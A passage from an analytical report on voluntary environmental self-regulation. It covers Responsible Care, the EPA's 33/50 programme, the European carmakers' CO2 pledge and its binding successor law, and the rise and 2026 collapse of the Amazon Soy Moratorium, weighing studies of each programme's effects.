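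Barnett and King think the programme worked by making firms more open. Members gave thousands of plant tours and worked with local officials on emergency plans. The association spent millions on advertising and improved the service that put emergency crews in touch with chemical experts. Barnett and King didn't measure how much any of this contributed, but greater openness would explain how a programme could calm investors without reducing emissions. In the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, King worries that such programmes may gain "undue credence" with regulators and the public.

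Investors may also have had better reasons to be calm. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, turned from pollution to serious workplace accidents in the same industry, and later researchers count it among the studies in which self-regulation improved performance. An accident makes headlines and hurts the whole industry, whereas few people notice slightly higher routine emissions. Firms protecting a shared reputation are therefore likely to work harder at preventing accidents than at cutting emissions.

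### Expulsion and outside inspectors

The code had more effect on the companies that chemical makers did business with. Nash describes a study of 16 medium-sized members, some of which said Responsible Care had changed little inside their plants. But all 16 had begun to check the safety of the carriers that transported their chemicals, and a handful had stopped using distributors that fell short.

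The distributors responded in 1991 with a code of their own, which they enforced. Their association suspended several members that missed the first self-assessment deadline in 1992. It expelled three in 1995 for refusing to submit their environmental policies to an outside reviewer, and later nine more for refusing inspections. Distributors accepted this partly because the alternative was a separate inspection by each of their suppliers. A chemical maker can also punish a careless distributor by buying its services elsewhere, which is much easier than punishing a competitor.

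Lenox and Nash (2003) compared these two programmes with those of the forestry and textile industries, using data on more than 4,000 firms. Nash's chapter shows that the four programmes differed widely around 2000 in how they monitored members and what penalties they could impose.

| Industry | How it checked on members | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical makers (Responsible Care) | Self-assessment, with an optional review | Telling other members who was behind |
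| Chemical distributors | Compulsory outside inspection | Expulsion |
| Forestry and paper | Optional outside inspection | Expulsion |
| Textiles | Members' own reports | Peer pressure |

Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, reports that at least one programme attracted firms that polluted more than others, and another attracted firms that polluted less. Only the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members. The example of the clean and dirty firms would lead us to expect this, but Lenox presents the link with expulsion as speculation. With only four programmes, other differences between the industries could explain the pattern.

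King and Lenox drew a similar lesson from nuclear power, where the safety institute founded after Three Mile Island had a good reputation. The institute dealt with fewer firms, and regulation limited competition among them. It could also turn to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and twice passed its own findings about a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that a programme like Responsible Care probably needs well-informed outsiders who can impose penalties.

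The chemical makers' association eventually moved in this direction. It changed the programme's leadership and reportedly disciplined some members. In 2002 it announced that every member would need a certificate from an independent auditor. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. By 2002 the original codes required little beyond the law. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that laws and regulations covered 13% of the programme's activities in 1988 and 75% in 2002.

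King was hopeful about the reforms. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites evidence that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But the research he cites appeared in 2005, the year certification began, so it could not have measured certification's effects.

Vidovic and colleagues measured the effect of certification in a preliminary analysis of air emissions from 1995 to 2010. They compared the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants over the same years, to separate the effect of certification from industry-wide trends. Emissions fell in both groups. Members' emissions fell slightly more after certification began, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and members polluted more than non-members throughout the period.

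The rules in force by 2013 still made Responsible Care a condition of membership in the association. Companies had to publish environmental data and renew their certificates every three years, after audits of their headquarters and plants. The auditors checked whether a company had a working system for setting and pursuing goals. The standard set no limit on emissions, so a company could pass while polluting more than its competitors.

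## Programmes agreed with governments: toxic chemicals, car emissions and the wider record

Members of Responsible Care had little to fear from their trade association. A government can put more pressure on companies, since it can make them publish their emissions, inspect their plants and pass a law if they don't keep their promises. In the 1990s, officials in the US and Europe hoped these powers would help them reduce pollution by agreement, and sooner than they could by legislating. An American programme on toxic chemicals reached its target a year early, but European carmakers missed theirs.

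### Seventeen chemicals

The EPA launched its first voluntary programme, 33/50, in February 1991. It covered 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead, mercury and the solvent toluene. The programme was named after its two national targets, a 33% cut from 1988 levels by 1992 and a 50% cut by 1995. The targets applied to what factories released into the air, water and land and to what they sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal.

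Joining was easy because a company chose its own goal and deadline and could leave without penalty. In return, the EPA named members in its reports, sent them certificates and helped them share technical advice. When EPA (1991) announced the first results in July, more than 200 companies had promised cuts averaging 50%. About 10,000 companies had released at least one of the chemicals, and nearly 1,300 of them eventually joined. They included almost two-thirds of the largest polluters, so together they accounted for more than 60% of the 1988 total.

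The programme's final record, EPA (1999), shows that factories released or transferred 1.5 billion pounds of the chemicals in 1988 and half as much in 1994, a year ahead of the deadline. By 1995 members had cut their total by 64% and other companies theirs by 40%.

Of the 779 companies whose pledges the EPA could measure against 1988 levels, 186 fell short. The combined releases of those 186 were slightly higher in 1995 than in 1990.

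### How much of the cut the programme caused

About 40% of the cuts up to 1992 came before the programme began in February 1991, and companies outside the programme made about 26%, according to GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994), an audit for Congress. These two shares partly overlap, so members' cuts after the launch made up between 34% and 60% of the total. Releases of chemicals that the programme didn't cover also fell substantially, so the auditors thought changes in production or other unrelated factors might explain much of the decline. In a second report that month, GAO found it hard to tell whether the reported cuts were real and permanent.

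An international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, accounts for another part of the reduction. Two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and the US banned their production from 1996 under the treaty. One of the two, 1,1,1-trichloroethane, accounted for a fifth of the programme's total reduction by 1996. The total for the 15 chemicals that the treaty didn't cover fell by 50% between 1988 and 1995, so without the treaty the programme would have met its target roughly on time instead of early.

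The gap between members and outsiders is also less impressive than it looks. The EPA's totals imply these average yearly cuts:

| | 1988–1990, before the programme | 1990–1995, mostly during it |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 10.8% | 14.6% |
| Other companies | 3.6% | 8.5% |

Members were already cutting their releases about 7 percentage points a year faster than other companies before they were invited to join. Afterwards both groups made faster cuts, and the gap narrowed to about 6 points. On these figures, the programme attracted companies that were already reducing their releases and did not increase their lead over other companies.

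Such totals can mislead because they ignore differences in size, industry and location. Economists who tried to allow for these differences got conflicting results. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that joining significantly reduced chemical firms' releases between 1991 and 1993. Joining also reduced their immediate return on investment, although their expected long-run profits rose. But Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, studied manufacturers in 19 industry groups and concluded that the decline in releases from 1991 to 1995 was a trend independent of the programme.

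The largest estimate comes from *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008), which followed 319 manufacturers from 1989 to 1995. Innes and Sam allowed for changes that affected all firms in a given year, and for the possibility that firms which joined would have cut more anyway. They attributed a reduction of more than 45% of members' 1990 emissions, weighted by toxicity, to the programme. They say Khanna and Damon had found less than 19%.

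That figure warrants caution. Between 70% and 85% of the effect came in 1992, the first full year, which is quick if companies had to change their equipment. The same pattern would appear if companies joined with plans already under way, and a statistical correction may not remove that bias entirely. The sample also differs from the national totals. In the sample, the companies that stayed out had made larger percentage cuts before 1991, so they may have had fewer cheap cuts left to make.

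Two later studies of units smaller than whole companies also reached conflicting results. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, compared 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined. Plants that had also made their own commitments did not reduce their releases more than the others. That comparison would miss any effect of a company's promise that reached all its plants. *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) found that participants cut their releases significantly faster, though the effect was weaker in data on whole companies.

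Estimates of the reduction due to the programme therefore range from zero to nearly half of members' emissions. The programme may well have made some cuts happen sooner, but its widely reported early success was due in large part to trends that began before it and to a legally binding treaty.

### Fewer inspections for those who joined

Innes and Sam found that by 1995, joining had reduced inspections at a member's plants by between 26% and 37%, depending on the method, and the likelihood of an enforcement action by 44%. The EPA had said that taking part would make no difference to how it enforced the law. Companies seem to have expected more lenient treatment, since those that had faced an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 were about 12 percentage points more likely to join.

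Fear of boycotts may also have encouraged companies to join. They were somewhat more likely to do so if campaigners were boycotting products from their industry, although none of the companies in the sample was itself a target. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on inspections. Companies that sold directly to consumers were no more likely to join than others, so the hope of charging more for greener products probably wasn't a major motive.

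Innes and Sam see this as a sensible exchange, in which companies pollute less and regulators spend less on watching them. It also avoids the free riding that weakens many agreements, because only companies that join get the reward. However, whether the public gains depends on how much the programme reduced pollution, which is disputed. If it really cut members' emissions by 45%, inspectors could reasonably spend their time elsewhere. But if members were only following a trend, regulators relaxed their oversight of some of the country's largest polluters without getting any extra reduction in return.

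Later programmes offered such rewards openly. The EPA's National Environmental Performance Track gave members less frequent reporting and more flexible air permits. Mexico's Clean Industry Program in effect let companies delay inspections and possible fines if they obtained a certificate.

### A target shared by eleven carmakers

In July 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers Association (ACEA) promised the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, that the new cars its members sold in the EU would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, about 25% less than in 1995. ACEA represented eleven manufacturers, including Volkswagen, Renault, Fiat and BMW.

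The European Parliament had called for binding limits the year before the carmakers made their promise, and it objected in principle to an agreement. The Commission said it would consider legislation if the carmakers failed to keep it. ACEA assumed that its promise would be a "complete and sufficient substitute" for new rules on carbon dioxide or fuel consumption, according to the text in the Commission's *Implementing the EC strategy to reduce CO2 emissions from cars* (1998).

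The agreement set no targets for individual companies. Members agreed only "to make every endeavour to contribute" to the common goal. The Commission's reports would leave out individual companies' results, to avoid distorting competition between them.

Suppose each of the eleven companies had to cut its average from 186 grams to 140, and one with a tenth of the sales did nothing. The group's average would be 144.6 grams. That company would save the whole cost of improving its cars, while adding less than 5 grams to an average for which all eleven shared the blame. It would be in the same position as a polluter on the lake, except that the official reports would also help to hide it.

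ACEA was more careful about competitors outside the group. It made its promise on the understanding that other manufacturers would commit to an equivalent effort, and the Japanese and Korean associations accepted a target of 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2009. The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach to reduce CO2* (2010) gives the results in the same unit.

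| Manufacturers | 2000 | 2003 | 2006 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European | 169.2 | 162.5 | 159.7 | 152.3 | 145.1 |
| Japanese | 179.6 | 172.0 | 161.4 | 153.7 | 142.6 |
| Korean | 184.2 | 178.7 | 164.3 | 151.5 | 141.8 |

The European companies beat their estimate of 165 to 170 grams for 2003. They had expected progress to be slow at first and then speed up, but it slowed instead. In the three years after 2003, the average fell by less than 3 grams. In 2008 it was 152.3 grams, so the companies had made roughly three-quarters of the cut they had promised.

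Even that overstates what the agreement achieved. By 2006 it was fairly clear that the carmakers would fail, according to *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) by the campaign group Transport & Environment, and in February 2007 the Commission announced that it would seek binding limits. Several manufacturers introduced more efficient models in 2008, which the group attributed to the coming law, record oil prices and new taxes on high-emission cars. A recession then changed what people bought, and some governments paid drivers to scrap old cars.

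Companies' efforts varied widely. Zemo's *European new car CO2 emissions fell 3.3% in 2008* (2009) reports that BMW cut its new cars' average emissions by 10% in 2008 and Mazda by 8.2%, while nine of the fourteen large manufacturers in the ranking managed 4% or less. The companies furthest from the target generally made the most progress.

CORDIS's *ACEA commitment in compliance with competition rules* reports that the Commission examined ACEA's promise and found that it complied with competition law. Some of the same companies later broke that law by agreeing to limit how well they cleaned exhaust gases.

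### Binding limits and emissions on the road

The EU's 2009 law supplied the missing shares by giving each manufacturer its own limit, which was higher if its cars were heavier. It set an average of 130 grams for all new cars, phased in between 2012 and 2015. A manufacturer that exceeded its limit had to pay, but one with high emissions could pool its results with a cleaner company. A target of 95 grams followed for 2020.

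Manufacturers met the overall targets in the early years, but mainly in laboratory tests. The European Court of Auditors' *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars* (2024) found that average emissions from new cars fell by 16% in official tests between 2009 and 2019, but by less than 7% on the road. In 2009, cars emitted 17% more on the road than in the test, and by 2018 the gap had grown to about 38%. The auditors blamed the gap mostly on manufacturers exploiting loopholes in a test that dated from the 1970s.

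Judged by test results alone, the law looks only slightly better than the voluntary agreement. Average test emissions of new cars fell by about 1.4% a year from 2000 to 2008, when the agreement was in force, and by about 1.7% a year from 2009 to 2019. Giving each company its own limit removed one way to free ride, but it also gave companies a strong reason to do well in the test, whatever their cars emitted on the road.

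Two changes made the law more effective. A more realistic test became compulsory for new models in 2017 and closed about half the gap. Stricter targets took effect in 2020, and average emissions on the road began to fall steadily, mainly because the share of electric cars in new registrations rose from 2.2% in 2019 to 13.5% in 2022. Subsidies and tax breaks for buyers also helped. Emissions from combustion-engine cars on the road hardly fell over the whole period, because manufacturers made cars heavier and more powerful.

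The penalties also grew. Between 2013 and 2019, the few manufacturers that missed their limits, mostly makers of luxury sports cars, paid about €20 million in total. For 2020 alone, companies paid nearly €500 million. The auditors estimated that the industry might have avoided up to €13 billion more in penalties through concessions in the law. One concession counted each car with very low emissions more than once in a company's average.

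Even the improved test understated emissions from plug-in hybrids, which have both a battery and a combustion engine. They emitted 39.6 grams of CO2 per kilometre in the laboratory and 139.4 on the road, according to early data on cars registered in 2021. The test assumed that people would drive on the battery much more than they did. Drivers of company cars had particularly little reason to plug them in, since their employers usually paid for the fuel.

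### Doing enough to avoid a law

Carmakers offered a target in 1998 because they hoped to avoid a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) sets out a theory of this motive, called pre-emption. People who want a law have to spend time and money organising, informing themselves and lobbying, so a company can prevent the law by improving matters just enough that a campaign is no longer worth the trouble.

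Suppose pollution harms the residents of a town. A law would spare them harm worth 80, but campaigning for it would cost them 30, so they would be 50 better off. If the town's factories voluntarily remove harm worth 50, a law would spare the residents only 30 more, which is what the campaign would cost, so they no longer gain by campaigning. The factories stop there and avoid the remaining cuts, which are usually the most expensive, and the residents are as well off as they would have been after winning their campaign.

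How much the factories offer depends on how hard it is to organise against them. If the campaign cost 70, they would need to remove harm worth only 10. If it cost 90, they could do nothing, because the residents would never start. A strong environmental movement can therefore get results without winning a vote in parliament, by making its threatened campaign cheap to run.

There is some evidence that companies respond in this way. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat and found that American companies reduced toxic releases more where membership grew. Innes and Sam later found that companies operating in states where more people belonged to the Sierra Club, an environmental group, were more likely to join 33/50 and had lower releases. But such states may differ from others in many ways,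 and neither result shows that the companies prevented a law.

Maxwell and colleagues showed that pre-emption leaves everybody better off under certain conditions. In the town, the residents avoid having to campaign, and the factories avoid the cost of the last few cuts. That conclusion depends on several assumptions in the example.

First, the factories have to keep their word. If the residents disband and the promised cuts don't come, the residents have to organise again, after years of pollution that a law might have prevented. Something similar happened with the carmakers. Parliament called for binding limits in 1997, and the EU did not have them fully in force until 2015. The agreement can't fairly be blamed for the whole delay, since a law proposed in 1998 would also have taken years and might have been weak. The law the EU eventually passed had little effect on emissions on the road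 for a decade.

The comparison also assumes that no law would come without a campaign. If legislators were going to act anyway, the residents would have received the full 80 without campaigning, and would be worse off accepting 50. It assumes too that the people who campaign are the ones who suffer. A town that settles for cleaner air may leave most of the harm to people downwind, who had no part in the agreement.

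The companies also have a commons problem of their own, because those that make no voluntary cuts still benefit if other companies' cuts prevent a law. Preventing a law this way is easier when one company dominates an industry or a few large ones can coordinate. Companies also have to guess what a campaign for a law would cost and whether it would succeed, so they may offer cuts too small to prevent one.

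Fear of legislation doesn't explain every agreement. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000) points out that governments often run voluntary programmes when there is no serious threat of legislation. In the US, many of them offer companies little more than publicity and advice. The theory of pre-emption implies that companies would join such programmes readily and change little.

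The theory also makes the evidence on 33/50 harder to interpret. A threatened law would apply to every polluter, so companies might cut their releases whether or not they joined. A study comparing members with non-members could then find no difference, even though the threat had reduced everybody's pollution. This could explain part of what Vidovic and Khanna called an independent trend, but it would be evidence for regulatory threats rather than for the programme's certificates.

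### The record across many programmes

By 2011 the EPA listed more than 30 voluntary programmes with over 13,000 participating companies. Europe had a few hundred such programmes and Japan several thousand, according to Vidovic and Khanna. Researchers have tested very few of these programmes. Studies of US federal programmes have concentrated on a handful, including 33/50 and some energy-saving schemes, and have found mixed results.

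One reason is a lack of trustworthy data. Researchers could evaluate Responsible Care and 33/50 because factories had to report their toxic releases, but many other programmes rely on what their members choose to report. Vidovic and Khanna cite research which found that companies reported selectively to the US government's voluntary register of greenhouse gas reductions, and that the reductions they claimed might be no more than good publicity.

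The researchers Darnall and Sides combined the results of nine studies published between 1999 and 2007. According to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008), a trade press article, companies outside the programmes did 24% better than those in programmes that let members monitor themselves. Darnall thought the lack of outside checks allowed some companies to take credit for goals they weren't pursuing. She also suggested that companies outside the programmes may have set themselves harder targets.

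The finding fits the experience of Responsible Care before its outside audits, but the 24% figure is imprecise because it comes from only nine studies, which measured different things, including pollution, recycling and waste prevention. Adverse selection may also explain part of the gap.

The economists Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer gathered case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan. *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*, a summary in Resources, the magazine of a Washington research institute, distinguishes programmes by how governments set the terms. In programmes like 33/50, officials write the terms and invite companies to accept them, whereas the carmakers negotiated theirs.

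Morgenstern and Pizer concluded that deep cuts in pollution require mandatory programmes. They still saw a use for voluntary ones where a law would be slow to pass or very hard to administer, or where the likely benefits are too small to justify strict controls (Resources, *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs*). In most cases, governments have used voluntary programmes for pollutants that they had not yet regulated and might struggle to (Resources, 2007). The realistic alternative is often no rule at all, so a small improvement may be worth having, provided that the programme doesn't make a later law less likely.

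The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash reported more favourable results for ISO 14001, an international standard for how organisations manage their effects on the environment. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), they found that certified American plants complied better with air-pollution law than comparable uncertified plants. They explain this by comparing a voluntary programme to a club. Members must meet the club's standards, and in return they share in its good reputation, which outsiders can't. The reputation lasts only if the club stops members from neglecting the standards after joining.

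The comparison helps explain why so many programmes disappoint. A 33/50 certificate cost a company almost nothing, so customers and neighbours could learn very little about the company from it. An ISO 14001 certificate requires an outside audit, which makes it more expensive to obtain and harder to fake. But the auditors, like those of Responsible Care, check a plant's management system and do not hold the plant to an emissions limit.

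## The Amazon Soy Moratorium, 2006 to 2026

In the Amazon Soy Moratorium of 2006, the companies that bought most of the soybeans grown in the Brazilian Amazon agreed to stop buying from newly cleared land. Outsiders could check compliance by satellite. Farmers there then more than tripled the area they planted with soy, while clearing very little forest for it. Most of the companies left the agreement in early 2026, after Brazil's largest soy-growing state withdrew tax breaks from participating companies.

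### A promise made by the buyers

Soy was a major cause of Amazon deforestation in 2006. A Greenpeace campaign drew attention to this, and soy traders faced boycott threats and pressure from large customers abroad. They promised not to buy or finance soy from land cleared after a cut-off date, originally in 2006 and later July 2008. They ran the agreement through a working group with environmental organisations, which the government later joined. Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, report that the parties first thought of it as temporary and renewed it for short periods. In 2016 they extended it with no fixed end date, to last until Brazil's wider protection of the forest was good enough to do without it.

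The Associated Press' *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land could spur deforestation* (2026) describes how the traders enforced the rule. They used satellite images and the government's register of farms to find new clearings, then stopped buying from the farms responsible. Independent auditors checked each trader's list of suppliers every year. New clearings were easy to detect, as extra cows were in Törbel.

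The traders in the agreement bought about 90% of the Amazon's soy, so a farmer they turned away had few other buyers. Because the rule applied to whole properties, a farmer couldn't clear a new field, sell its crop to an outside buyer and keep selling the rest of his harvest to Cargill or Bunge, two of the largest traders.

Keeping the promise cost the traders much less than a filter cost the firms on the lake. They shared one monitoring system instead of each paying for its own, and they didn't run short of soy. Between 9.7 and 15 million hectares of suitable land had been cleared before the cut-off date, much more than farmers needed for new fields. A trader that broke the agreement would have gained a little soy and risked losing its most demanding customers.

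The agreement could also protect forest that no soy farmer owned. Suppose it costs a land speculator 1,000 reais to clear a hectare. If soy farmers will pay him 1,500 for it, he clears it. But if the main traders won't buy soy grown there, he may get only 900 from a cattle rancher, so he leaves the trees standing. Rausch and colleagues think this effect on the value of cleared land explains why many of the benefits appeared outside soy farms.

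### How much forest it saved

Before the agreement, nearly a third of the new soy fields in the Amazon directly replaced forest. Afterwards the share fell to almost zero, according to a 2015 study led by the geographer Holly Gibbs, which Rausch and colleagues cite. This is good evidence that farmers obeyed the rule, but it doesn't show how much forest the rule saved, because a rancher who sells an old pasture to a soy farmer can clear a new one farther into the forest.

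Robert Heilmayr and others addressed that question in 2020 by comparing actual deforestation with an estimate of what would have happened without the agreement. They looked at all the areas where soy was likely to expand, including land outside soy farms. They found that the agreement reduced deforestation there by 35% in its first ten years, saving 1.8 million hectares. These figures imply that people cleared about 3.3 million hectares in those areas instead of about 5.1 million.

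A simpler comparison by Imaflora, a Brazilian conservation group, gives a more dramatic result. Deforestation in the monitored municipalities fell by 69% between 2009 and 2022, while the Amazon's soy crop grew by 344%, mostly on former cattle pasture. But other changes in those years also affected deforestation, so the decline is a poor measure of what the traders achieved.

Rausch and colleagues built on the 2020 estimate to predict that, without the agreement, an extra 1.4 million hectares would be deforested over ten years, give or take 670,000. That is about 17% of the area cleared in the Brazilian Amazon over the past decade. Clearing it would release roughly as much carbon dioxide as Canada emits in a year. The forecast leaves out some recent changes, such as the growth of biofuel production in the Amazon.

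The three studies are not fully independent. Gibbs worked on all of them, and Lisa Rausch worked on at least the last two. The Swiss branch of the conservation group WWF funded the 2026 research, while WWF's Brazilian branch and Greenpeace Brazil, both former members of the working group, were supporting the agreement in court. These ties don't make the results wrong, but they are a reason to want confirmation from researchers with no connection to either side.

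The main study that contradicts them was also one party's evidence in the court case. In it, the Brazilian Institute of Competition and Innovation concluded that the agreement had not reduced deforestation in the Amazon, and a farm lobby used the study against the traders. Specialists consulted by Repórter Brasil (2026), an investigative news organisation, said the study's method was flawed. A letter in Science, *Revive Brazil's soy moratorium* (de Oliveira, Fearnside and Börner, 2026), supported the view that the agreement had worked and urged Brazil to strengthen it.

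### Public enforcement and the Cerrado

Like the traders, the government tried to protect the forest. In 2004 it launched a plan that included penalties for illegal clearing detected by satellite. By 2012, when both the plan and the moratorium were in force, deforestation had fallen to historically low levels.

Later events help to separate the two. President Jair Bolsonaro shelved the plan, and deforestation rose by about 60% during his term, from 2019 to 2022, even though the traders kept their agreement. His successor, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, revived the plan in 2023. Deforestation then fell by 71%, according to government figures in ABC News' *Brazil says Amazon deforestation fell to the lowest level since 1988* (2026).

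The moratorium could not protect the Amazon by itself. People also clear forest for cattle and to claim land, and a soy trader has little influence over someone who never expects to sell soy or soy land. Rausch and colleagues argue that private promises can still limit the damage when public enforcement weakens. That may be true of the Bolsonaro years, but we can't tell from the national total how much worse those years would have been without the agreement.

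The moratorium and the law also reinforced each other. The traders needed the government's farm register to match a clearing to its owner, and they made illegal clearing less profitable by keeping crops grown on that land out of the best market. Under the Forest Code, Brazil's main law on clearing private land, an owner who clears too much may be able to bring his farm into compliance later. But the moratorium excluded the cleared land indefinitely, which gave speculators a stronger reason not to buy it.

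The moratorium did not cover the Cerrado, the savanna to the south and east of the rainforest. A company that refuses soy from new fields in the Amazon may buy more from new fields in the Cerrado, so savanna is lost instead of rainforest. Rausch and colleagues acknowledge evidence that some of the pressure moved there, though they still consider the moratorium the most effective voluntary supply-chain policy ever adopted. The large supply of old pasture in the Amazon would have limited this shift. Any resulting loss in the Cerrado must be subtracted from the 1.8 million hectares to judge the agreement's benefit to Brazil as a whole.

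### Why farmers objected

The Forest Code requires farmers in the Amazon to preserve 80% of their land and lets them clear the other 20%. The moratorium penalised them for clearing any land. A farmer could therefore clear land legally, and the companies that bought nine-tenths of the region's soy would still refuse his crop.

Lucas Beber, president of the Mato Grosso Soy Producers Association, told the Associated Press that the agreement overruled Brazil's environmental law and singled out soy farmers. He also said it served European customers, who now buy less than 14% of the country's soy exports. The farmers had not made the promise but had to change how they used their land. The successful communities Ostrom studied mostly let the people who lived under a rule help change it.

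Mato Grosso, a state that grows about 29% of Brazil's soy, argued that companies remained free to join any agreement they liked, and that it was only deciding who should get its tax incentives and public land. Justice Flávio Dino summarised this defence in his vote in *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT*, a case before Brazil's Supreme Court (the STF). The state also said that it wanted to reduce regional inequality, and that restrictions beyond the law were holding back poor municipalities in the Amazon. A state that offers tax breaks to develop farming does have some reason to withhold them from companies that refuse to buy from lawful farms.

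Rausch and colleagues dispute how much farmers lost under the agreement. Most of the clearing since 2008 was illegal, so ending the agreement opens only about 739,000 hectares of legally cleared land suitable for soy, most of it on properties that don't grow soy. Existing soy farms in the Amazon have only about 60,000 hectares of forest left that they could legally clear, less than 1% of the area under soy. These farms could have planted soy on another 1.7 million hectares without clearing forest or violating the agreement.

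They also compared soy prices in areas the agreement covered with those in nearby areas it didn't, and found no consistent difference in what farmers received. They take this as a sign that the traders had not fixed prices. But the average price of the soy the traders bought excludes farmers whose crops they refused. If the agreement saved forest by lowering the value of newly cleared land, people who owned such land, or hoped to, bore that loss. The figures suggest that they were seldom established soy farmers and more often people hoping to profit as farming expanded into the forest.

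### How the agreement came apart

In 2024 Mato Grosso passed Law 12,709, which denied tax incentives and grants of public land to agricultural companies that joined agreements like the moratorium. Rondônia and other soy-growing states passed similar laws. Left-wing parties asked the Supreme Court (STF) to strike down the laws of Mato Grosso and Rondônia. According to the challengers' account in the STF's *ADI 7774 MC / MT* (2025), the Mato Grosso law covered any buying policy that avoided crops or cattle from recently cleared land.

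Dino, who was in charge of the Mato Grosso case, at first suspended the state's law. On 28 April 2025, after hearing from the governor and the legislature, he partly changed his mind. He still thought the moratorium valuable but accepted that a state could choose the criteria for its own tax incentives. The court's president, Edson Fachin, explains in his vote in STF's *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT* (2025) that this restored the law's central article from 1 January 2026. The traders therefore had eight months to decide what to do.

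Meanwhile, the agriculture committee of Brazil's lower house complained to the country's competition authority, CADE, that the traders were acting as a cartel. Farming interests dominate the committee, and its chairman grew soy, according to Brasil de Fato's *Brazil's agribusiness giants quit Soy Moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026). In August 2025 CADE suspended the moratorium while it investigated. It objected to the traders' joint refusal to buy and their sharing of commercially sensitive information, and gave them ten days to comply or face fines, according to the campaign group Mighty Earth in *Brazil Suspends Amazon Soy Moratorium*.

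CADE's board voted on 30 September to lift the suspension until the end of the year. Bloomberg Law's *Brazil Regulator Agrees to Keep Amazon Soy Ban Through 2025* (2025) reports that a board member wanted to give companies and government agencies time to reach an understanding. Supplier audits could continue in the meantime. In November, Dino took up the wider dispute over the moratorium, and the Supreme Court paused related cases nationwide, including CADE's investigation.

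The tax law still took effect on 1 January 2026. Four days later ABIOVE, the trade association whose members include Cargill, Bunge and the Brazilian company Amaggi, announced it was leaving the moratorium. Beber said the state estimated that companies in the agreement received about 4 billion reais ($743.5 million) a year in tax incentives. That would be about $15 a tonne if spread over the whole Mato Grosso crop.

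A trader that stayed while its rivals left would have paid more tax than they did on the same beans, and would have had fewer companies to share the cost of monitoring with. Membership had cost little for nearly twenty years, so few companies had a reason to leave. The state then made membership expensive, although it did not ban it.

The state's governor, Mauro Mendes, called the withdrawal a victory and said companies would now follow the Forest Code like any other Brazilian. ABIOVE said the moratorium had left an "undeniable legacy" and that each company would meet its customers' demands separately. No participant formally declared the agreement over, but the government's head of deforestation control, André Lima, considered it finished, comparing it to a marriage that one spouse had left.

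### The Supreme Court's ruling

On 12 August 2026, seven months after the traders left, the Supreme Court ruled that the moratorium did not violate the constitution, but it also upheld the state laws that had caused the moratorium's collapse. *STF valida moratória da soja, mas mantém restrições com "ideia de equilíbrio" de Dino* (Macia, 2026) reports that Dino called this an "idea of balance". Under the ruling, companies may choose their soy suppliers, and states may decide who gets tax breaks and land.

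Four justices fully agreed with Dino. Fachin accepted the moratorium but would have struck down the state restrictions, because he thought governments should not use taxes to penalise companies for protecting the environment more than the law requires. Three others thought CADE should judge whether the moratorium was valid. The court instead ordered CADE to shelve its cases, including claims for compensation, as Richter (2026) reports in *Maioria do Supremo decide validar Moratória da Soja*. CADE therefore never made a final decision on whether the agreement broke competition law.

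The ruling gave companies some protection against sudden changes, since states must wait 90 days or until the following year, depending on the case, before taking away their incentives. But states can still take them away, and the threat of that loss had driven the traders out of the moratorium.

Dino said the moratorium could continue to exist tomorrow. Sá Pessoa (2026) reports in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium* that ABIOVE welcomed the legal certainty but spoke of the agreement in the past tense. Mato Grosso's growers promised to fight any future agreement that restored the same restrictions. Greenpeace Brazil's lawyer, Angela Barbarulo, saw a contradiction in recognising the moratorium's environmental importance while upholding laws that could weaken it.

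The state laws may also hurt Brazil's exporters. In June 2026 the office of the US Trade Representative cited the Mato Grosso law in a decision that was the legal basis for a 25% tariff on Brazil. The office reasoned that pressuring companies to drop their promises removed a private incentive to curb deforestation and gave Brazilian producers an unfair advantage.

### What could replace it

Most of the traders still have their own public commitments to reduce deforestation, but Rausch and colleagues expect these to work less well than the joint rule. A company can sell soy from old farmland to customers who ask for it and soy from new clearings to other customers. Farmers who cleared their land long ago would supply the first group without changing anything, and farmers who had just cleared forest would still have buyers.

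Some in the industry would rather rely on better enforcement of the Forest Code. Federal prosecutors already run a scheme in the state of Pará in which each trader checks its own purchases against common rules and hires an auditor to examine a sample. As many as a quarter of soy properties have some illegal clearing, so better enforcement could do a lot. But it would not discourage legal clearing, and separate checks by each company could leave gaps that the moratorium's single system did not.

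Others have proposed reviving the moratorium with a cut-off date of 2020, to match a European Union law on imports linked to deforestation. The later date would make the moratorium easier for farmers to accept, but it would also reward people who cleared forest between 2008 and 2020. It would encourage more clearing by people who hope the date will move again, as it did from 2006 to 2008.

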